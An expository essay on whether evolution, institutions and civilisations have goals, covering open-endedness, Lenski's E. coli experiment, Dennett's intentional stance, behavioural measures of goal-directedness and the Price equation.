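# Whether evolution, institutions and civilisations have goals, and why their outcomes diverge without a planner

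## The question and the terms it needs

Natural selection and human civilisation have both produced complicated things that work well and that nobody planned as a whole. Natural selection, the process by which inherited traits spread when their carriers leave more offspring, led from single cells to birds, oak trees and people. People went from using fire and wheels to building computers and space stations. Neither process has converged on one best product. Bacteria still thrive alongside birds, and people still make wheels as well as computers.

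Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who studies such processes, described human invention as a tree of discoveries that "isn't heading anywhere in particular" in a 2020 podcast interview (Brain Inspired, *BI 086 Ken Stanley*). He thinks the same of evolution. He calls both *open-ended*, meaning that they keep producing new kinds of results without a fixed final target. Stanley argues that the most creative processes known have no objective, and that evolution would not have produced human beings if it had been aiming at them.

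Critics can answer that the variety has more ordinary causes. Organisms and people occupy different niches (sets of conditions and resources in which one way of living, or one type of solution, does better than its rivals), people's preferences do not add up to a single ranking, and nobody can plan the whole. Results would therefore diverge even if every organism and person were pursuing a goal. The dispute extends to superintelligent AI, which Stanley has debated with the podcast host Liron Shapira, but much of it depends on how people use a few words.

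### What the terms mean

A system is *goal-directed* when we can predict or explain its behaviour well by an outcome it tends to bring about, even when its starting point changes or something disturbs it. For example, a commuter who takes the bus when the trains stop, and walks when the buses stop too, has the goal of reaching the office. A system can be goal-directed without consciousness or a brain. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recounts that Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow treated goal-directedness as a matter of structure, in which a system senses the gap between its current state and a target and acts to reduce it.

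*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) reports a more recent definition by Francis Heylighen that does not require a sensor. Heylighen calls a system goal-directed to the extent that disturbances do not push it out of the region from which it returns to its usual state or pattern. He derives the classical signs of a goal from this idea: the system reaches the same end from different starts, persists, changes its route when necessary, and has several parts working together. A marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl would pass a loose version of this test, so "goal-directed" means little unless one specifies which disturbances the behaviour survives.

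Some philosophers doubt that goal-directedness describes the system alone. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measurement of goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. This objection is less damaging than it sounds to a definition based on prediction, because some models predict better than others regardless of who builds them.

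An *objective* is a measure or target, not yet achieved, by which a process ranks its options. Someone whose objective is to run a marathon in under four hours ranks training plans by the finishing time they expect from each. A *constraint* is a condition that every candidate must meet to stay in the process. The yearly roadworthiness test for cars is a constraint because it takes failing cars off the road but does not rank the ones that pass.

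Stanley relies heavily on this difference. In the Brain Inspired interview, he says that surviving and reproducing, which people often tell him is evolution's objective, cannot be a target that life is still moving towards, because the first organism had already done both. It is a constraint that removes whatever cannot copy itself. He still thinks this constraint affects what evolves. If an organism had only needed to reach a certain mass, with its offspring supplied from outside, he expects that inert lumps would cover the Earth. A constraint can therefore strongly shape results without specifying any particular one.

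That seems right, but a process can both prune and rank. Licensing rules out some taxi drivers, for example, and passengers still choose the quicker cab among the rest. If some organisms out-reproduce others when all of them have met the constraint, that at least looks like a ranking, and the point about the first organism does not rule it out.

*Convergence* means that different starting points, or separate runs of a process, lead to similar results. For example, students who leave a lecture hall by different doors and cut across the same lawn will wear a single path to the gate. Biologists use the word in nearly this sense. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* defines it as similar traits evolving independently in different lineages. Computer scientists use it differently. Stanley complains that machine-learning algorithms "converge", meaning that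 a single run stops finding anything new because it has either found its answer or got stuck.

A *unified planner* is one decision-maker that compares whole outcomes and directs all the parts towards the one it ranks highest. A cook who plans a dinner is a unified planner for that meal. At a potluck supper, each guest chooses a dish with some care, but no one plans the whole meal, so four guests may bring potato salad. The essay *Intelligence or Evolution?* describes the present world as more like a competitive marketplace than a unified decision-maker, which suggests that most of human history has also lacked a unified planner.

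### Divergence within a history and between histories

"Evolution diverges" can mean two things. *Divergence within a history* means that one run of a process produces many different results side by side. *Divergence between histories* means that repeated runs from similar starts end in different places. Either can occur without the other. Each branch of a supermarket chain stocks thousands of different products, but the range is much the same in every branch, so the divergence is mainly within a history. Driving rules diverge between histories, since each country settles on one side of the road and neighbouring countries may settle on different ones.

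One laboratory experiment shows both kinds of divergence, and also convergence. In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from two ancestral strains that differed only by a neutral marker. Each population lives in a flask with glucose as its limiting food. Every day the researchers move 1% of it to a fresh flask, which allows six to seven generations before the next transfer. The experiment is still running. Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* records that it returned to the university in September 2025. The laboratory in charge reports in barricklab's *80,000 Generations* that the bacteria have passed 80,000 generations, with two of the twelve populations slightly behind.

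How much the populations converged depends on whether one compares growth, genes or individual letters of DNA. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) reports that a typical population's fitness (roughly, its competitive success in the flask) rose by about 70% over 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differ in fitness by only a few percent. In the populations with ordinary mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that changed a protein fell in 2% of the protein-coding genes, but researchers very rarely found the same mutation in two populations.

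At around 31,000 generations, the bacteria in one flask evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the medium from the start for other reasons. None of the other eleven populations had done so by 66,000 generations. Lenski rules out a shortage of mutations, because each population had undergone billions of them. The trait required an unusual rearrangement of DNA that switched on a transporter gene, and even then the cells grew well on citrate only if they already carried certain other mutations. This is divergence between histories and a clear case of *path dependence*, which means that the final outcome depends on early and often accidental events.

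Divergence within a history occurred in one flask, where two lineages have coexisted for more than 40,000 generations. One competes better for glucose, while the other does better on acetate, a waste product that the cells release into the medium. According to Michigan State University, this surprised researchers, who had expected such a simple environment to leave one winning strain. Li and Barton (2024), in *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, applied a new statistical method to the experiment's genetic data and found signs of competing lineages beyond those described earlier.

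The same distinction is easy to lose on the scale of all life. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if the "tape of life" were rewound and run again, and he doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would reappear. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* explains that he started from the Burgess Shale, a bed of very old fossils, and suspected that the survivors from that period survived because of accidents such as environmental catastrophes, not because they were superior. According to *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, Gould used "contingency" to mean both that unpredictable events occur and that a given path is open only if certain earlier events have happened, and the citrate flask fits this second meaning well.

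Gould asks about replays of evolution, whereas Stanley is amazed that one process produced all of living nature from one root in a single run. The millions of living species don't show what a replay would produce, because a second run might produce the same ones. This is a problem for anyone who starts from those species to argue that evolution has no goal and then cites Gould in support.

*Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* contrasts Gould's view with that of Simon Conway Morris, who holds that evolution repeats itself because a finite set of niches allows a finite number of engineering solutions. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, adds that similar traits have often evolved in separate groups of animals, plants and yeasts through independent mutations in the same genes. These are good reasons to expect some predictability.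 But these lineages all share Earth's single history and inherited many of those genes from common ancestors, so they are imperfect substitutes for a replay from the beginning. Lenski's flask experiments are real replays, but only of a very small part of evolution.

A goal-directed system reaches its outcome even when its starting point changes. If repeated runs end in different places, that counts against the process having been directed at any one of them. It may still have been directed at something the runs share, such as higher fitness in the twelve flasks. Variety within one run is weaker evidence against a goal, because a process could produce the same spread of results every time.

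### Parts, whole and process

The question is also ambiguous about what is supposed to have the goal. It might be the parts, such as organisms, people or firms; the whole they make up, such as a species, a state or a civilisation; or the process that shapes them, such as natural selection or a computer search.

The philosopher Samir Okasha draws part of this distinction for biology. According to Robert A. Wilson's review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha separates ascribing goals to the products of selection from ascribing them to selection itself. A cactus, for example, is a product of selection, and one can treat it as an agent that "wants" to survive and has spines to keep plant-eaters away. Okasha finds such talk well grounded so long as the organism's traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. He thinks that talk of selection as an agent often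 overreaches and causes confusion.

A goal at one level does not guarantee the same goal at another. When pigeon breeders choose which birds may mate in order to get broader tails, they give the selection process an objective that the pigeons know nothing about. Individuals can also have goals when the larger process has none, as in Stanley's example of the vacuum tube. As far as he recalls, people first built vacuum tubes for experiments with electricity, and the tubes later became a component of early computers. The inventors had goals, but building a computer was not one of them. Stanley counts this as a step without an objective, because the creative moment came when somebody let go of the original purpose. A critic could equally say that everyone involved, including the later engineers, was pursuing an objective throughout. Both descriptions can be true, because Stanley is describing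 the path from tube to computer and the critic is describing the people involved.

Whether a whole has a goal is a separate question from whether its parts do. Every civil servant in a ministry may have ambitions, and the ministry may or may not behave as though it had an ambition of its own.

### The two inferences

Much of the argument about whether evolution, institutions and civilisations have goals relies on one of two inferences. The first is that eyes, wings and cities work so well that something must have been aiming at them. The second is that the products vary so much that whatever made them was not aiming at anything. Stanley rejects the first. His case against objectives rests partly on the second, and a good part of its persuasiveness comes from the diversity of life and invention, but he also draws on the argument about constraints and his experience with search algorithms.

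Both lack what makes a thermostat goal-directed, which is its response to disturbance. When somebody opens a window, the temperature drops, the heating comes on, and the room returns to 20 degrees. The temperature alone is not evidence of a goal, because a mild afternoon in May can also bring a room to 20 degrees. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts a target that a designer assigns to a machine with a living thing's tendency to maintain the conditions of its own existence, and a thermostat has only the first. If the tenants of a hundred flats each set their own thermostat, temperatures will vary widely across the building even though every thermostat is pursuing a target.

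A city's restaurants raise the same problem on a larger scale. A big city may have thousands, from noodle bars to steakhouses, which together feed an enormous number of people every evening. This can happen without anyone aiming at it. Each owner is trying to make a living, diners differ in taste and budget, and a tenth pizzeria on the same street earns less than the first noodle bar. It would be wrong to infer from the well-fed city that somebody had planned its dinners, or from the variety of menus that the owners had no goals.

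The variety also does not settle whether the whole has a goal. The manager of a food hall may choose twenty stalls so that no two sell the same thing, and on an ordinary evening the hall will look much like a busy street. The difference appears when a noodle stall closes, because the manager looks for another noodle stall, whereas on the street the premises go to whoever can pay the rent.

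## How a goal is inferred from behaviour, and where the inference fails

An observer can tell the food hall from the street without interviewing anyone, by watching what happens when a noodle stall closes. People make inferences like this all day and are usually right. When a neighbour takes an umbrella out on a cloudy morning, we conclude that she wants to stay dry, and we would expect her to borrow one if she had left hers on the train. The inference is much less reliable when the thing observed is not a person, and philosophers and computer scientists have spent decades trying to determine when it holds.

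### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described the everyday method of predicting behaviour, which he called the *intentional stance*. An observer treats a thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer then predicts that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs.

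Some predictions rely on physics, such as what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner, and others rely on design, such as when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance is useful where neither method is practical. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman on the telephone asks the caller, who is bringing the boss to dinner, to pick up some wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who knew only physics could predict the same thing, but would have to calculate the car's braking at every junction.

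Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts much of its behaviour. But the method may work on everything. One could describe the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and the lectern would behave exactly as predicted. Dennett replies that this description gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs and desires to match.

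It is less clear whether the resulting goals are facts about the system or about the person predicting it. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) says that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. Ten years later he discouraged the reading that goals therefore depend only on the observer. He argued that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective matter. In his example, a Martian can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 General Motors shares by telephone. The Martian still misses a real pattern if it does not see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

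Dennett also explains why simple systems can be interpreted in so many ways. A thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment, so little about the mechanism is specific to warmth. Fewer descriptions of what it is doing fit as we add abilities, such as detecting shivering occupants, using geographical information and buying fuel from the cheapest dealer. We therefore learn more about a system's goal from varied responses than from a long record of one response.

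### Persistence, plasticity and the ball in the bowl

An older approach leaves out beliefs and desires. Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Gerd Sommerhoff wanted an account of goal-directedness that would cover people, simpler living things and machines, and that the philosopher Ernest Nagel built on his work. Nagel looked for two signs of goal-directedness in a system, *persistence*, which is returning to its course after a disturbance, and *plasticity*, which is being able to reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points.

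The water content of mammalian blood, which stays at about 90%, is a standard example. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains that the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change until the content is back near 90%. The system corrects for disturbances in either direction and from many starting points.

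The marble that rolls back to the bottom of its bowl also passes the test. Nagel admitted that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would pass, which would make the term "goal-directed" superfluous. He therefore added the condition that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent of each other, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. The marble fails this condition because its position in the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back.

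Bedau offers several pendulums as counterexamples to Nagel's condition for goal-directedness. One hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, so two independent variables govern it. Another has a steel bob above a magnet, so two independent forces pull it back. Both satisfy some version of the condition, but neither seems more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum.

Nagel later required that the system's own structure, and not just the laws of nature, produce the balance between disturbance and correction. He had in mind a steam engine with a Watt governor, whose moving arms regulate the engine's speed. The correction stops when an engineer disconnects the governor, but the marble's correction also stops when somebody smashes the bowl, so this doesn't distinguish the engine from the marble.

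Bedau concludes that the marble lacks value, and that no amount of added complexity would make it goal-directed. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, the same rolling would be good for the animal and would be part of a goal-directed system. This account fits the blood example well, but it is harder to apply to a civilisation, because a city's restaurants benefit its inhabitants whether or not anything is aiming to feed them.

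A more practical response is to give up the sharp boundary and ask which disturbances the behaviour survives. A strip of modelling clay across the side of the bowl will stop the marble, which cannot roll uphill now in order to get lower later. A mouse that smells cheese behind a low wall may well walk round it. Both the marble and the mouse are persistent and plastic, but the mouse can still head for its target after a disturbance that would stop the marble.

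Even then, behaviour may not settle which goal the system has, and Okasha thinks it leaves the goal "heavily underdetermined". He also thinks that attempts to define goal-directedness by persistence and plasticity have failed, and the marble is only one of his reasons. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up, so a system can have a goal that it never reaches and that no longer exists. Nobody doubts that people have goals, yet they often drop one aim for another and show little persistence.

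### Some utility function always fits

Okasha's complaint has a mathematical counterpart. Having a goal is often described as maximising a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that every possible behaviour fits some utility function.

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so saying that a system maximises one has no content until we restrict which functions are allowed. Suppose a robot only twitches, and its utility function assigns 1 to the exact history of its movements and 0 to every other possible history. The robot has maximised its utility perfectly. Dennett's lectern example has the same problem and a similar remedy. Economists restrict the functions when they test whether a shopper's purchases at different prices fit one stable ranking of goods.

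*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods in which a computer observes behaviour and infers what reward the behaviour might be maximising. A reward that is the same for every outcome always fits, because it rules nothing out. If every outcome is worth 5, every action is as good as any other, so whatever the agent did was optimal. This is an even simpler way to fit any behaviour than the robot's tailor-made utility function, which specifies everything after the event.

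Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann pointed out that behaviour alone does not distinguish an agent's goals from its errors. For example, an uncle who loses at chess to his niece every Sunday may want to win but play badly. He may also want to lose and be good at doing so, or he may have no preference and move the pieces out of habit. With suitable details, all three explanations predict the same moves.

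Let $R$ be what the agent wants, $p$ the procedure that turns wants into actions, and $\pi = p(R)$ the resulting behaviour. A perverse procedure $p'$ does for any $R$ what $p$ would do for $-R$, so $p'(R) = p(-R)$. An agent that wants $-R$ and uses $p'$ behaves exactly like the original agent, because $p'(-R) = p(R)$. So does an agent that wants nothing and has a fixed habit of doing $\pi$.

More observation does not help distinguish the three agents, since they would act alike in every possible situation, including untested ones. Preferring simple explanations does not obviously help either, because reversing two signs barely lengthens a description, and a bare habit may have the shortest description of all.

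In ordinary life we get past this by making assumptions. Dennett's rule is to attribute the desires a system *ought* to have, which for people include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. We assume the uncle wants to win because most people who play chess do. That assumption is sensible, but it comes from our knowledge of people, not from his moves. Nobody has a comparable list of desires for evolution or for a civilisation.

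### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right.

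To compute the score, we first specify the mouse's decision (whether to go left or right), what that decision can respond to (the position of the cheese) and the goal the mouse may have (getting the cheese, with +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it).

To model how a mouse with that goal would behave, MacDermott and colleagues consider every average level of success a mouse could reach, so that imperfect mice can also count as having goals. For each level they take the behaviour with the highest *entropy*, a measure of randomness, because this keeps other assumptions about the mouse to a minimum. With a single decision, this gives each option a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ is how reliably the mouse follows its goal. At $\beta = 0$ the mouse is equally likely to take either option, and as $\beta$ grows it takes the better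 one more often.

One then compares these model mice with the real one. A model scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did, averaged over the mouse's behaviour. The best model's score, minus the score of a random guess, is the goal-directedness of the mouse with respect to cheese:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{*}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D} \big(\log \pi^{*}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \tfrac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\big)\Big]$$

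Here $\pi$ is the real behaviour, $\pi^{*}$ ranges over the model mice for the utility function $U$, $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the decision can depend on, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

Suppose a chooser repeatedly faces two options, with the better one on a random side each time, and takes the better one 90% of the time. The best model also takes the better option 90% of the time, which means $\beta = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. Its average score is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. A random guess gives each option a probability of one half and scores ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The goal hypothesis therefore gains about 0.37 nats per choice over random guessing (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). A chooser who always took the better option would gain 0.69 nats, the most that two options allow.

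The same sum gives the score for other rates of success. MacDermott and colleagues work through the 80% case.

| Choices that go to the better option | Gain over random guessing, in nats per choice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

Each choice adds a little evidence, and the evidence accumulates. If the chooser takes the better option in nine of ten choices, the goal hypothesis makes that exact sequence about 40 times as probable as coin-tossing would. After twenty choices, with the worse option taken twice, the factor is over 1,500. A weak tendency takes far more data to detect, because a chooser who is right 60% of the time provides only about a twentieth as much evidence per choice as one who is right 90% of the time.

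The definition rules out the constant reward, because if every outcome has the same value, all behaviours are equally successful. The most random of them is a coin toss, so the gain over random guessing is zero. The definition handles the twitching robot by letting the investigator limit what the goal may be about. For the mouse, the investigator may consider only preferences about getting the cheese. There are then effectively three utility functions to try (for cheese, against it and indifferent), so the investigator can't tailor one to fit the behaviour.

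If the investigator also allows preferences about the system's own actions and a rich enough set of utility functions, every system that acts predictably gets the maximum score for goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

The safeguard therefore depends on the investigator choosing sensible variables. A mouse that ignores cheese and looks for its nest will score close to zero if nobody records the nest. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and say the score measures the evidence that a set of variables provides, so a low score does not show that there is no goal.

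The measure also doesn't solve the problem of telling goals from errors. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 with respect to cheese, the same as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the first mouse's score could be given a minus sign, but the sign would only show that the mouse does worse than chance, and a mouse that wanted the cheese but pursued it incompetently would get one too. The model mice also make a mistake less often the worse it is for their goal, so an agent with a systematic blind spot would fit the model badly however much it cared about the goal. The method gives a definite answer only by making a definite assumption about error, and probably no behavioural measure can do better.

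### Wide goals, narrow goals and means

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares. An agent must cross from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top edge, while the wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. When they made the agent act at random more often, its score on the measure fell towards zero, as it should.

A second experiment is more relevant to large processes such as evolution. The researchers enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and examined agents that pursued it perfectly. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew. Many ways of behaving do well when the target is large, so success is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When the researchers instead had the computer search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agents headed for the nearest target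 squares, so a narrower goal than their real one explained their movements better.

Many different outcomes count as "staying alive" or "prospering", so a lineage or nation that achieves one of these gives weaker evidence of aiming at it than a salmon does by reaching one particular stream. An observer may also infer a more specific goal than the system has, because the nearest way to satisfy its broad goal was always the same.

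A theorem in the same paper raises a similar difficulty about means and ends. If an agent's decisions can affect a final outcome only through certain intermediate states, its behaviour will look at least as goal-directed towards those states as towards the final outcome. Consider a student who can enter medical school only by passing an examination. Her revision is at least as good evidence that she wants to pass the examination as that she wants to be a doctor. MacDermott and colleagues see an advantage in this, because observers need not look arbitrarily far into the future to detect a goal. But observers will often be unable to tell from behaviour which goal is the final one.

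### The objections of Rajcic and Søgaard

Rajcic and Søgaard, who hold that goal-directedness is not an objective property, direct much of their criticism at this measure. Some of it concerns goals that a system cannot influence. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching desperately for cheese may behave like one that is just wandering. A stone cannot move, so staying still is the best it can do to reach cheese or achieve any other goal. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every path the mouse takes is optimal for reaching the black hole.

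MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for anything it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in such cases, so all behaviours tie, and that the black hole's status depends on how one sets up the model. The second point seems weak, because if every path ends in the black hole and only that outcome counts, all behaviours have the same utility and the score is zero, as with a constant reward. But a zero score does not distinguish a mouse that does not want cheese from one that wants it and has no chance of getting it. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that would help. It first measures what a system is able to do, then measures how much of that ability the system uses for a given task.

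Their objection about the grain of a goal is harder to answer. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it may or may not be satisfied with securing the cheese now and eating it tomorrow. A tennis player may be trying to win, or to win in under an hour. Adding a condition to any goal gives a slightly different goal, and the behaviour seen so far may fit both. Some of these questions can be answered, for example by offering the mouse another piece, but the list of possible conditions is endless. The four-square target shows that a measure can rank the wrong grain above the right one. One response is to make a less specific claim. It may be safe to say that the mouse is after food even when it is not safe to say that it is after this cheddar.

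The third objection matters most for societies. The standard causal models describe one agent in an environment that does not reason about the agent. If two mice are in the grid and each can see what the other does, their decisions depend on each other, and these models do not allow such circular dependence. Game theory can handle it, but the investigator must assume either that the mice are cooperating or that they are competing, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

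The example of the two mice again raises the problem of telling goals from errors. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and its rival's right response depends on which it is. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude only that a failure to measure goals in such a setting is no evidence that the goals are absent. It may just be evidence of an inadequate model.

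Some models still predict better than others, whoever builds them, so goal-directedness need not depend on the observer. But the objections do show that a goal-directedness score means little without the list of outcomes, the level of detail and the model of error used to calculate it.

### What interventions and internal evidence can repair

Many of these ambiguities arise because the observer watches behaviour without changing the situation. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their score applies only to the situations in which the behaviour occurred. If the cheese had always been on the left, a mouse with a fixed habit of turning left would have earned a perfect score of 0.69, but moving the cheese once would have revealed the habit. They suggest that such changes may distinguish true goals from goals that merely happened to fit the behaviour.

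An intervention can help show what an animal is seeking when observation alone cannot. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day. Okasha reports the philosopher Larry Wright's argument that experiments with artificial light can settle what they are seeking, which is a roughly constant level of light. The *benefit* of the habit is something else. Wright thought it was a steady supply of oxygen, and Okasha thinks it is more likely the avoidance of predators. In a lake with ordinary daylight, light and safety would go together, so an observer could not tell which of them the plankton were tracking. An experimenter can separate the two by using a lamp.

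Psychologists use a similar test on rats. After a rat learns to press a lever for food, the experimenter conditions it to stop valuing the food. If the rat presses the lever as before, Anthony Dickinson counts the pressing as a habit. If it stops, he concludes that the food was its goal. In his second test, a different action begins to produce the food, and the rat has to learn the change. He argues that rats pass both tests. Okasha finds the second too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to work out which action causes which reward.

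Interventions can separate two explanations only if they predict different behaviour. Moving the cheese can rule out a habit of turning left, because a taste for cheese would then produce different behaviour. The three versions of the chess-playing uncle are defined to behave identically under any intervention on the board, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the system or assumptions like Dennett's about what it ought to want.

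Internal evidence can overturn a plausible explanation. *Portia* spiders take long detours round obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. They seem to survey the ground before setting out, which looks like planning, but Okasha describes experiments indicating that they follow a simple rule, steering at each moment by whether they can see horizontal lines. The spiders still pass Nagel's tests, because they reach their prey by many routes, but the claim that they plan those routes fails.

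Okasha suggests that goal-directed processes may all involve an inner state that represents the end point and helps to bring it about. He leaves open whether this covers cases like the growth of a tadpole into a frog. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* takes a related view of organisms and AI systems, and proposes interventions to test whether a system merely appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one.

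Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that systems contain goals that can be found. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that very different internals can implement the same goal, so a goal has no single signature. The networks were tiny, and raw weights are an unpromising place to look for a goal, so the result is weak evidence about methods that examine a system while it is working. They also cite a more informative study, in which Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity in mice that tracked the animals' progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this as showing that mice can reach a goal without representing the goal itself. If so, a search for a stored representation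 of the goal would miss what guides them.

They propose putting systems into realistic simulations and observing how persistent the systems' behaviour is and how sensitive it is to circumstances. This amounts to intervention on a large scale, and it is a good idea for anything you can copy and rerun.

### Evolution and civilisation as hard cases

Nobody can rerun the history of life or of civilisation. Calculating MacDermott and colleagues' score requires trying out different behaviours in the system's environment, and they say that observational data alone are not enough. Lenski's flasks allow such experiments for bacteria on glucose. On a larger scale, some biologists have used separate lineages that evolved similar traits to argue that long evolutionary trends are persistent and plastic. Civilisation as a whole has only one record, which includes a few accidental experiments such as plagues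 and the isolation of some continents from others.

A single record also makes it easy to repeat the mistake of the lectern, which is to assign a goal that predicts nothing new. Someone who knows that evolution produced human beings can say that this was its goal all along, but the record fits a goal of producing beetles equally well. The description would deserve some credit if it had predicted something we did not already know when we framed it. Okasha urges special caution because many psychological studies suggest that people, from an early age, see purpose where there is none.

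It is also unclear what counts as a decision in evolution or a civilisation. The mouse chooses between left and right. In evolution, one might treat each mutation, each death or each change in how common a gene is as a decision. Each of these gives a different set of options for a random guess, so the score would depend on which one is used. A civilisation has too many candidates, since billions of people make purchases, pass laws and abandon inventions, all in response to each other. This is the problem of the two mice on a much larger scale. One can measure a single parliament or firm, but the result will describe only that parliament or firm.

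The measure also allows all the decisions in a society to be treated as those of a single agent, but the result can be badly misleading. Suppose that each of a town's 1,000 office workers goes to the centre on 90% of weekday mornings. The hypothesis that the town is trying to fill its centre gains 0.37 nats per worker, or about 370 nats every morning, which is overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis that the workers decide by tossing a coin. But nobody in the town wants a full centre, and most of the commuters would prefer an emptier one. If the employers moved their offices to the ring road, the workers would go there instead, and nothing in the town would act to fill the centre again.

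## Whether natural selection pursues anything

To show that evolution has a goal, we would need to find a process that brings the outcome back after a disturbance. The town had no such process. Natural selection is the obvious candidate in evolution, so we need to know what it does between one generation and the next.

### The Price equation

In a hypothetical population of four dandelions, which can set seed without a mate, two plants are 8 cm tall and two are 10 cm. Each short plant leaves one descendant and each tall plant leaves three, so the average *fitness*, which here means number of descendants, is two. If the seedlings grow exactly as tall as their parents, the next generation has two short plants and six tall ones, and the average height rises from 9 to 9.5 cm. If poor soil also stunts every seedling by 0.2 cm, the average rises by only 0.3 cm.

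In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any such change into these two parts:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{1}{\bar w}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)\Big]$$

Here $z_i$ is the height of plant $i$, $w_i$ is its number of descendants, $\Delta z_i$ is the difference in height between the plant and its offspring, and a bar marks an average. The covariance measures how height and fitness vary together. For the dandelions it is 1, and dividing by the average fitness of 2 gives the gain of 0.5 cm. The other term gives the loss of 0.2 cm.

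*The generalized Price equation* (2020) explains that the covariance term measures how average height changes when the shares of tall and short plants change but each plant's height stays fixed. The remaining term measures the effect of changes in height, with the new shares held fixed. Biologists often associate the covariance with selection and the remaining term with how parents pass on a trait. The two can have opposite effects. If the soil stunted the seedlings by 0.8 cm, the dandelions would get shorter on average even though selection favoured tall plants as strongly as before.

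The Price equation can't show whether evolution has a goal. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, calls it a mathematical equivalence, meaning that it only rewrites the total change in another form. It would also hold for a shoe shop that reorders whatever sold best. But it does show that selection, measured by the covariance, depends only on the present plants' heights and numbers of descendants. The equation has no term for a height that dandelions are heading towards, whereas an equation for a thermostat would have to include the 20 degrees set on the dial.

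### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Perhaps selection raises fitness itself. If we replace height with fitness in the Price equation, the covariance becomes the covariance of fitness with itself, which is its variance and cannot be negative. The four dandelions have fitnesses of 1, 1, 3 and 3. The variance is 1 and the average is 2, so average fitness should rise by a half, to 2.5, provided each seedling leaves as many descendants as its parent did.

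The geneticist R. A. Fisher published a much more general result in 1930 and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Sexual species complicate matters because parents pass on single genes, and their offspring combine those genes in new ways. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, explains how Fisher dealt with this. Each variant of a gene has an *average effect*, which is roughly the change in fitness we would see on average if we gave a random individual one more copy of it. The *additive variance* is the part of the variance in fitness that we can account for by adding up these effects. For one gene, the theorem is then

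$$\Delta_F \bar W = 2\sum_i (P'_i - P_i)\,\beta_i = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar W}$$

where $P_i$ and $P'_i$ are the frequencies of variant $i$ in this generation and the next, $\beta_i$ is its average effect, $\sigma_A^2$ is the additive variance and $\bar W$ is average fitness.

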